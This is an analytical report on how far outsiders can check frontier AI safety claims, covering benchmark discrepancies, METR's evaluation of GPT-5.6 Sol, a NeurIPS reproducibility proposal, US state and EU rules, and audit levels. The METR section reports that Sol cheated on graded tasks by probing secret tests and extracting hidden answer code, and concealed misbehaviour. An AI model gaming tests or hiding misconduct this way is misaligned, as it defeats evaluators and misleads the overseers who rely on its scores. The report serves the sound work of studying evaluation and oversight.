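OpenAI's chart gave its own GPT-5.5 a score of 88.0%, almost four points ahead of Mythos 5. Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5 would make it a tie. R&D World elsewhere cited a score of 83.4% for GPT-5.5 from OpenAI's launch material for that model, which would put Mythos 5 clearly ahead. Different harnesses or settings probably explain most of these differences, but the published scores could support ranking either model first or calling them tied.

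Even a single tester can get different results for the same model. Artificial Analysis measured Astra at 59.1% on the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0 for its Intelligence Index. In a separate comparison of coding tools, Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Astra in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and got 56%. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored about three points lower in Codex, so using a company's own tool does not always raise the score.

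Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, so three percentage points is about two tasks. Artificial Analysis ran each task three times, but with so few tasks the 95% margin of error around a score of 59% is still about 12 points each way. These results would support a developer's report of 58% for Astra, but they would be much weaker support for a claim that Astra was better than a rival that scored 52%.

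### How to count cheating

METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 show that a score can depend heavily on the grading rules, even when everyone agrees about what the model did. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, the model hid code in a trial submission to reveal information about the secret tests used to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

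| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out of the calculation | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting a cheat as a failure probably underestimates the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding cheats left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR did not consider any of the three resulting estimates robust.

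If a developer had published only the 11.3-hour figure, or only the 270-hour one, an outsider could have rerun the tests and reproduced it without learning that it depended on a disputed scoring rule. Launch documents should therefore report how many attempts the testers disqualified and what the score would be under other rules.

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion is plausible, but it depends partly on OpenAI's own scores, so it is not a fully independent check of them.

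### Cost

ARC Prize's twelve runs of Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $17,000 to $50,000 each, and about $359,000 in total. A university group might afford one run, but it would not have learned from that run alone how much the harness affected the results.

Money is rarely the main obstacle to repeating public coding tests. In Artificial Analysis's comparison of coding tools, Astra cost an average of $7.09 per task. At that price, running all 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 three times would cost roughly $1,400.

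Tests with expert participants are the hardest to repeat, and Anthropic relied on one for its strongest evidence about new biological weapons in the June 2026 card. Six biologists with PhD-level training, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists, including two world-leading experts on this disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. Two of the general microbiologists' teams beat all the specialists' teams on both scientific quality and feasibility, which suggested that Mythos 5 had made up for their lack of specialist knowledge.

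With six teams, this result could easily be luck. If all six were equally good, general teams would take the top two places one time in five. A second trial would therefore be very valuable, but whoever ran it would need world-leading specialists, independent experts to grade the plans, and access to Mythos 5.

### Models and tests that change

Both models in a comparison can change or become unavailable before outsiders can repeat it. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 soon after launch because of the US export order, so outsiders could not test either model for a while. Anthropic also wrote in the model card that it had designed the classifiers for broad coverage so that it could launch quickly, and would make them more precise later. Fable 5's 94th place on GPQA Diamond may therefore be a poor guide to the same product's performance after a few months. By September, Anthropic had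 released successors to both models.

Benchmarks change as well. Fable 5 scored 64.9 on Artificial Analysis's index in June and 50 on the September version, both times with Opus 4.8's help. Artificial Analysis had replaced some of the tests with harder ones, so the fall does not show that the model got worse. Vals AI has archived Terminal-Bench 2.1 and no longer runs it on new models. Artificial Analysis's *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* lists a version 4.1 with the same 66 tasks but updated programs for checking the results, so the same model could get a different score.

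A developer can do little about changes to other people's tests, but it can keep old versions of its models available. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders need stable access to the same version of a model even after a newer one replaces it. Without this access, outsiders cannot replicate a result, and a developer can more easily publish only its best runs.

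### Evaluators with privileged access

A developer can remove some obstacles by giving an outside evaluator access before release. To test GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up OpenAI's harness and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR therefore did not face the refusals that spoiled many tests of Fable 5.

Charnock and colleagues would still class this kind of access as *black-box*, because the evaluators can send requests and read the output, including the reasoning, but cannot examine the model's internal workings. *Grey-box* access lets them see some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. *White-box* access lets them see everything and train the model further, which may bring out abilities that prompts alone do not.

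Deeper access creates risks and extra work for the company. Evaluators could leak secrets, misuse a model version without safeguards, or carry know-how from one developer to another. The company's staff also have to supervise them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with measures that are routine in other industries, such as temporary accounts and secure rooms for reading documents.

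Outside evaluators are often short of time as well as access. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. If a tool breaks during such a short evaluation, the evaluators may not have time to fix it and rerun the test, which would make the model look weaker than it is. Charnock and colleagues put the longest assessments at more than 20 working days, which is enough time to design tests for a particular model and rerun any that go wrong.

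Readers learn about the UK institute's work partly through the developers. The June 2026 card, which Anthropic wrote and edited, includes the institute's findings in sections on hacking ability, the strength of the cyber safeguards, the model's behaviour and how easily people can monitor the model's reasoning. Anthropic wrote that outside testers' results contribute to its launch decisions, though it ran most of the tests itself.

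METR published its own findings on Sol, but it had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text. The two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of the review. METR could publish anything based only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on confidential material. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". An earlier METR report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max appeared under the same kind of agreement.

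Nothing suggests that OpenAI abused this right. The published text includes the model's high rate of cheating and incidents in which it concealed its misbehaviour, both unflattering to OpenAI. But if a company did block a damaging report, the public might never know it existed.

Testing before release also cannot answer some questions. METR found it reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. If a future model misbehaved less, it might have improved or learned to avoid detection. METR thought evaluators could tell the difference only with deep access to the company's internal systems.

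### What evaluation reports leave out about the evaluators

METR's note on its agreement with OpenAI is useful because readers seldom get this information. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced models from 2023 to 2025, written by developers and outside organisations. It gave each report zero, one or two points on nine items, such as the method, the evaluators' identity and their access to the model. The points measure how thoroughly a report covered each item, not how good the evaluation was.

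| Information | Reports that gave at least some of it |
|---|---|
| Evaluators' expertise | 12 of 20 |
| Evaluators' background | 3 of 20 |
| Access to the model, computing resources or time limits | 7 of 20 |
| Selection of evaluators, conflicts of interest or contracts | 3 of 20 |
| Peer review or quality checks before publication | 4 of 20 |
| Conditions under which the findings would be out of date | 0 of 20 |

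The scores were lowest for selection, conflicts of interest and contracts. Only three reports earned any credit on this item. All three came from developers, and they mostly disclosed information about the people who provided human scores for comparison, not about the evaluators. The reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute earned no credit, which is surprising because outside evaluators are supposed to add independence.

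These omissions make results hard to interpret. If an evaluator reports finding no dangerous capability, a reader should know how long it had to test the model, whether it could switch off the safeguards, and whether the developer paid for the work. Staufer and colleagues propose that evaluators add an *audit card*, a short structured account of these details, to their reports or to the developer's system card.

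Staufer and colleagues also interviewed ten experts, including people who design evaluations and write the reports. Some reports omit details about the evaluators because of time pressure, or because the writers think a good technical account is enough. Outside evaluators depend on companies to grant access voluntarily, which may discourage them from publishing awkward details about the terms of that access. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that more reporting takes time from testing, and that readers can't easily verify what evaluators disclose about themselves. Evaluators who worry about privacy could describe their backgrounds as a group, without names.

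Twenty reports are a small sample, and the three-point scale is crude. Reporting has also improved in some respects since then, as METR's 2026 note shows. Even so, the missing items are easy to supply. An evaluator could state its contract terms, its access and the length of its test in one paragraph without revealing anything that would help an attacker.

### Open weights

A model with downloadable weights avoids many of the problems with Fable 5. The downloaded version does not change, and no company can withdraw people's copies. Testers can also run the model privately, without sending secret questions to the developer or having safeguards outside the model interfere.

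To repeat a result, an outsider needs the test as well as the model. GLM-5.3 was one of the leading open-weight models in Artificial Analysis's September ranking. Anyone with enough computing power can run it on Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose tasks are public. It also scored 62.2% on AutomationBench-AA, a test of office work, but outsiders can't repeat that result even with the model's weights, because Artificial Analysis used 657 tasks that the public cannot see. SecureBio didn't need open weights to find the discrepancy in o3's virology scores, because it had the questions and could use the closed model.

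Outsiders can repeat only some of DeepSeek's safety tests for R1. They can download the weights and rerun the public benchmarks, but not the in-house ones unless DeepSeek shares them. They also cannot check the higher safety rating, which depended on a risk control system that runs outside the model.

Large open models can also be expensive to run. Qwen3.8, one of the models in the September ranking, has 2.4 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would take up 2.4 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Most outsiders would have to rent hardware or pay a hosting company to run the model. If they used a hosting company, they would again depend on someone else to tell them exactly which version they were testing.

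## Which standards, laws and review arrangements would make safety claims checkable?

Outsiders can test a downloaded model however they like, but for most leading models they depend on what the developer agrees to show them. A conference could reject papers whose authors withhold the evidence for a safety claim. A legislature could require disclosure, or a company could show its evidence in confidence to an outside reviewer. A published summary may help anyone interpret a score. A confidential review may let a few experts recompute the score or rerun the test, but everyone else has to trust them.

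### A rule for conference papers

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The four Oxford computer scientists, who posted the paper in May, argue that elsewhere in machine learning, researchers expect bigger claims to come with more of what is needed to rerun the work. In AI safety, they say, the claims that companies use to justify releasing a model often come with the least evidence. They call this an "evidential inversion".

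The researchers rank five kinds of claim by how easily a reader can check them. Teams that report a score on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, usually share their code and weights, and everyone has the same test set. The questions in general-knowledge tests are often public too. But a developer that reports how many harmful requests its model refused tends to publish only the percentage. A red-team finding on weapons may be a few sentences with no account of the procedure. For an overall verdict that a model poses little risk to society, the researchers found almost no method that a reader could trace.

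This ranking is their own judgement, not a count of published claims. They accept that part of the pattern has an innocent explanation, since test materials on weapons are much more dangerous to publish than photographs. But danger doesn't explain all of it, because developers also commonly withhold their instructions to graders and their reasons for choosing a danger threshold, and few attackers would learn much from either.

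Vishwarupe and colleagues use Claude Mythos Preview as their example because they consider Anthropic's disclosure the most cooperative they could find. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two outside bodies published their own evaluations. Outsiders still could not reproduce the safety claims, because Anthropic had redacted important sections and relied heavily on internal methods.

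The rule would cover papers arguing that a highly capable model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or adequately safeguarded. A model would count as highly capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a threshold from the European Union's AI Act. The rule would also cover any paper that reports testing whether a model helps with weapons, carries out cyberattacks autonomously, replicates itself or deceives strategically, whatever the model's size and the test's result. Otherwise, researchers could avoid the rule by testing a small but dangerous model, or by not drawing attention to the danger.

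Authors would have to list every safety claim in the paper. For each one, they would name the evidence a reviewer needs, state how much of it they can share and describe the main uncertainties. They would also state which version of the model they tested, whether they tested it offline or in real use, and which tools and safeguards were running. Much of this overlaps with the STREAM standard, which Vishwarupe and colleagues cite. The list would also give readers a single place to see all the developer's safety claims and the evidence for each, which long launch documents often lack.

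### The three tiers, applied to a biological claim

How strongly authors could state a claim would depend on who can see the evidence.

| | Public | Controlled | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Publishing the evidence adds no material risk | Publishing would be risky, but experts can review the evidence in confidence | Even confidential review is not feasible |
| What the authors share | Questions, code, grading rules, model version and instructions for a rerun | The evidence with a panel or approved auditors; a summary and the reasons for redactions with everyone | The claim and the reasons for withholding the evidence |
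| What the paper may conclude | Whatever the results support | A strong but qualified conclusion | Nothing about thresholds, safeguards or fitness for release |

Suppose a company submits a paper on the invented biology test in which its model answered 23 of 33 questions correctly. The company concludes that the model could not help a novice make a biological weapon.

If the questions are harmless, the claim belongs in the public tier. Anyone who can use the same version of the model could then rerun the test. But the minimum requirements don't include the model's answers, so a reader without access to the model might not be able to recompute the figure of 23. Adding those answers would take the authors very little work.

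If the questions describe how to alter a pathogen, the claim belongs in the controlled tier. A confidential panel would see the questions, the grading rules and the score for each answer, so its members could recompute the result and perhaps rerun part of the test. The public would get a summary and a 200- to 500-word statement from the panel on whether the evidence supports the claim. These would help readers interpret the score but not check it themselves.

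If the company cannot show anyone the evidence, the claim falls into the restricted tier. The paper could still report that staff ran a test and that the model got 23 answers right. It could not conclude that the model was unable to help a novice, and the conference would not accept it as empirical safety research if its main result depended on that claim. Vishwarupe and colleagues call this "right-scaling", which means shrinking a claim to fit the evidence that reviewers can see. It is the most valuable part of the proposal, because a company can currently state a conclusion just as confidently whether or not anyone outside has seen the evidence.

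The researchers also invented a case to show what a panel might write. In it, a developer gives its model 2,400 weapons-related requests and concludes that the model is below a danger threshold. The panel accepts this conclusion with three reservations. The automated grader disagreed with most human graders on about 8% of a sample of 200 requests, the testers gave the model no tools for acting as an agent, and nobody checked whether the model had recognised the test. At that rate of disagreement, about 190 of the 2,400 grades would be in doubt, which could change the verdict if the score was close to the threshold.

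A reader could find a further problem from a few lines about the test conditions, without seeing any secret material. The invented paper is about training a model to refuse dangerous requests, but according to its description of the test, the developer had relaxed the model's refusals. It is hard to see how such a test could measure the effect of the training. The imaginary panel does not mention this problem, and Vishwarupe and colleagues may not have intended it.

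### Objections to the conference rule

The most obvious objection is that some evidence is too dangerous to share. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that other fields already let small groups of trusted experts examine sensitive material. Ethics boards read patients' records, cleared reviewers assess classified research, and security teams examine software flaws before they become public. NeurIPS would judge only how well the evidence supports a paper's claims and would not certify that a model is safe.

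Another objection is that repeating an offline test provides little evidence about how a model behaves in real use. The researchers concede that reproducibility does not remove this uncertainty, but they reply that authors would have to state how the test differs from real use, so that readers can take the difference into account.

Companies might also stop submitting papers, though Vishwarupe and colleagues think most would continue, because peer review gives their work a legitimacy that a company website does not. They add that if a company cannot accept even confidential review, that is a reason to doubt its claim.

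This reply holds for papers, which a conference can reject. But companies make most of their safety claims in documents such as system cards, over which conferences have no power. NeurIPS also meets once a year, while Anthropic published four system cards between June and September 2026.

The proposal could therefore influence launch documents only indirectly. Its first phase adds just five questions to the form that authors already fill in, and requires no panel or legal agreements. A company could answer the same questions at the front of its next system card. If researchers came to answer them routinely, companies would find it harder to defend leaving them out of system cards.

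### What American state laws require companies to publish

Laws can set requirements for the documents that companies publish when they launch a model, and California's SB 53 was the first to do so. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

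These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set danger thresholds, assess models against them and apply safeguards. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

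A company can put all this in a system card or model card, so the law makes a voluntary custom mandatory for the largest developers. It does much less to make the contents checkable. Developers must summarise their results but need not give the number of questions, a sample question, details of the elicitation or a human baseline, so readers may be unable to interpret a score even when the summary fully complies. A California State Assembly committee analysis described the bill as "very light-touch".

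SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. This gives state lawyers a reason to examine the evidence behind a safety claim, which readers of a system card cannot demand to see. It might also lead companies to word their claims more cautiously. A developer could reduce its legal risk by replacing "the model is safe" with "we believe the risk is low", without doing any more testing.

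New York followed with the RAISE Act. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the original law in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The amendment brought the law closer to California's and, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its publication duties are almost word for word the same as California's.

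New York's law differs by creating an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. That power seems broad enough for the office to require reporting of the number of questions, the margin of error and the other details in STREAM without a new law, though it may not do so.

### The European Union's different approach

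The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives more information to the regulator than to the public. The chairs who led the drafting describe it on a Future of Life Institute page as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act. One of its three chapters covers safety and security, and the European Commission says that chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

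BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that a company that signs the code must give the EU's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before it puts a model on the market. The report describes the risks, the company's analysis of them and its safeguards. The public is entitled to much less. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies should publish high-level summaries when this is needed to reduce risks, unless the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer". Companies must also keep detailed records of their safety work for at least ten years.

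The AI Office could therefore be well placed to question a safety claim about a model even when the public has received no information about it. Investigators could also use the records later to reconstruct what a company knew. However, the Code may give university researchers little beyond what the company would have published anyway.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
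| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | Voluntary code from 2025 |
| Public | Framework; summaries of risk assessments and results at release | The same | The same, with machine-readable summaries and a redacted audit report | High-level summaries when needed to reduce risks |
| Regulators only | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months; reports of critical incidents within 15 days | The same, but incidents within 72 hours | The same, but incidents within 72 hours | Model Report before release; reports of serious incidents |
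| Details the public may not see | Redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal reasons | The same | The same | Anything beyond a high-level summary |

The American rules on internal use matter because a company may use a model for months before releasing it, or may never release it. Anthropic's argument about the automation of AI research concerns this kind of use. In all three states, the regulator receives only a summary of these assessments, and the summary is exempt from public-records laws. Officials could ask whether the reasoning is sound, but they could not recompute a score from the summary.

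A company that redacts a published document must describe the kind of information it removed, explain why as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the redacted information for five years. These rules are sensible but easy to sidestep. Because the laws require only summaries, a developer can leave out an awkward detail instead of redacting it, and readers then get no notice that something is missing.

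### Annual audits in Illinois

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the California and New York laws, which rely on companies to report on themselves, with the Illinois law, which adds independent verification. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that he did so despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws that regulate AI developers.

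The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire a third party to audit its compliance every year, starting in 2028. The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of anything the company has published under the law. The company may require the auditor to read them on company premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls.

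A company that set its danger thresholds too high could still pass this audit by following its own framework, because the audit doesn't assess whether a model is safe. The auditor doesn't have to rerun any tests. But the section of the law that the auditor must check also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who took that ban seriously would have to look at the tests behind the company's main safety claims, and could probably recompute some of the scores from unredacted documents and supporting records. One who took it less seriously could check only that the required documents exist.

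The law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which are well developed for company accounts but not for AI safety, so much will depend on the first few audits. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that lawmakers clarified the auditors' qualifications and the audit's contents after Anthropic and others raised concerns, and postponed the effective date from 2027 to 2028.

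Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Regulators also get the redacted copy. This is a surprising weakness, because the officials who enforce the law may see no more of the audit than the public does. The law exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public-records requests, so its drafters evidently expected that regulators might obtain one, but the audit provisions don't require the company to provide it.

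Illinois also wants the summaries of risk assessments in a machine-readable format, to make claims about models easier to verify. This would help projects such as Evaluation Cards, which have to collect results from thousands of scattered pages, but it wouldn't supply details that a summary omits, such as the number of questions.

An annual audit is also slow compared with the pace of releases. By the time an auditor found a fault in a June system card, the company might have replaced the model twice. The fine is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the law covers, with $500 million in annual revenue, the higher fine would be 0.6% of that revenue. The damage to the company's reputation from an unfavourable audit report would probably hurt it more than the fine.

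### Confidential review and embedded evaluators

Some companies go further than any of these laws require. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that, under Anthropic's April 2026 policy, the company publishes risk reports with as few redactions as possible and gives private versions to external reviewers.

Confidential access let METR interpret the argument in Anthropic's February report far better than an ordinary reader could, and the public learned from METR's critical review that a well-informed outsider disagreed. But METR could have missed a mistake that Anthropic made before writing the report, because finding one may require examining the test records behind it.

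The company's control over publication also matters. Anthropic, for example, had the right to veto publication of METR's later review of part of the August report. When a company has a veto, readers should give more weight to an unfavourable review than to a favourable one, because the unfavourable review was published even though the company had a reason to block it. A favourable review might be one of several, and readers can't know about any that the company blocked.

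Embedded evaluators work inside a company, so they do not have to rely on a finished report. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for them in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to having them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment. By October, Anthropic had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

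With that kind of access, evaluators could in principle check a claim at all four levels, from interpreting a score to testing the claim by another method. They might also notice problems that no test of the model would reveal. For example, someone who could read the operating records might have found out, before Anthropic disclosed it, that the company's biological filters were off for millions of contractor chats.

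The public gets much less from the arrangement, because METR cannot publish everything that led to its conclusions. The pledges are also voluntary, so a company that promised access in September could narrow it the following year, perhaps just when its models had become more dangerous. A law could prevent this by requiring access, as Illinois does for annual auditors.

### Levels of assurance

The statement "Outside experts reviewed our safety work" could describe an afternoon spent reading a draft or six months of work inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels that would show readers how much confidence an audit justifies. Brundage works at AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits. The paper has 48 authors, including staff from METR and Apollo Research.

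They define an audit as rigorous verification of a company's safety and security claims by a third party with deep access to non-public information. At the first of four levels, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mostly judge only a particular system. At the second level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. At the fourth level, the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

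Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for developers of advanced models and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The third and fourth are not yet feasible because auditors would need new technical methods, such as ways to analyse information too sensitive to hand over. An embedded team with an employee's access seems closer to the second level than a review of a written report does. Nobody can yet promise the public that a determined company could not mislead its auditors.

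The levels would be useful even if companies changed nothing else. Suppose two companies each announce that auditors confirmed their model was below a weapons threshold. Without the levels, the announcements would look the same. With them, a reader would know that an audit at the first level depended more on the company's word than one at the second.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of only confirming the company's, so that they can test a claim by another method. They want each finding to expire when its assumptions no longer hold, because a change to a model or its safeguards can make a conclusion misleading within days. An audit of a classifier, for example, might expire when the company updates the classifier. None of the reports that Staufer and colleagues examined set such an expiry condition.

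### Cost and the shortage of reviewers

For companies with revenue above $500 million, the main obstacle is probably expert time rather than money. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that a panel of five to seven people would spend 40 to 60 hours in total on each paper, or 200 to 300 hours on a trial with five papers. That is roughly six to 12 hours per person for each paper, which is enough to read the questions, recompute the scores and perhaps rerun a small automated test, but far too little to repeat a laboratory trial with novices.

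The plan would start with at most five papers a year and add capacity if it worked. Claims with no hazardous content could go to a single expert. Universities, government institutes and independent evaluators would divide the work by speciality and use secure facilities they already have. This is realistic for a conference, but audits of whole companies take weeks or months, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the number of auditors will have to grow quickly without a loss of quality.

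### Independence

The companies pay for most of this work, or at least decide who gets access. Illinois forbids a developer and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids payments that depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year, so an auditor that wants to keep the contract has a reason to be lenient.

Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts that make it harder for companies to seek out a lenient auditor, public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on ways to fund auditors independently of the companies they audit. For conference papers, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that the organisers assign the reviewing body, so that authors cannot pick the most lenient one. A state could similarly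 assign auditors itself.

Strict rules on conflicts of interest reduce the number of eligible reviewers. Under the conference proposal, panel members could not review anyone they had written a paper with in the past five years. *Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 authors, including many of the best-qualified people in the field, and none of them could review the others until 2031. The rule is probably still worth having, even though the field already has few reviewers.

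*Frontier AI Auditing* was written partly by people who work for organisations that could carry out the audits it recommends. The recommendations may still be right, and the people who know most about auditing will often be auditors, but legislators should also consult people who would not benefit from the auditing work.

### Secrecy

Brundage and colleagues say that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security firms they pay to attack their systems. They offer this as a reply to companies that might object that every additional reader increases the risk of a leak. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict agreement. Vishwarupe and colleagues would keep logs of who opened each file and forbid local copies. They would also hide the authors' names from the panel, though experts would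 probably recognise a leading model from the test materials.

The public's objection is harder to answer. If only insiders and their chosen reviewers see the evidence, readers must trust two organisations instead of one. This is still an improvement, because a false claim would survive only if both were careless or dishonest. The improvement is bigger when the reviewer publishes its methods, its level of access and its reasons, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. They also recommend giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, which is more than Illinois requires.

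### Box-ticking

Audits can become a routine of checking that documents exist without checking whether they are true. The Illinois law could easily lead to this, because it is much quicker for an auditor to confirm that a company published a framework than to assess a biology test. Brundage and colleagues also worry about this "checkbox exercise". They propose a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the US body that supervises auditors of listed companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want independent researchers to study the quality of audits and publish their findings.

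A list of claims like the one in the NeurIPS proposal would give auditors a more demanding checklist. An auditor could choose claims from a system card at random and ask for the records behind each one. If the records failed to support ten of a card's 100 safety claims, a random sample of ten would include at least one unsupported claim about 67% of the time, and a sample of 30 about 98%. The auditor could publish how many claims it checked and how many failed without revealing any test questions.
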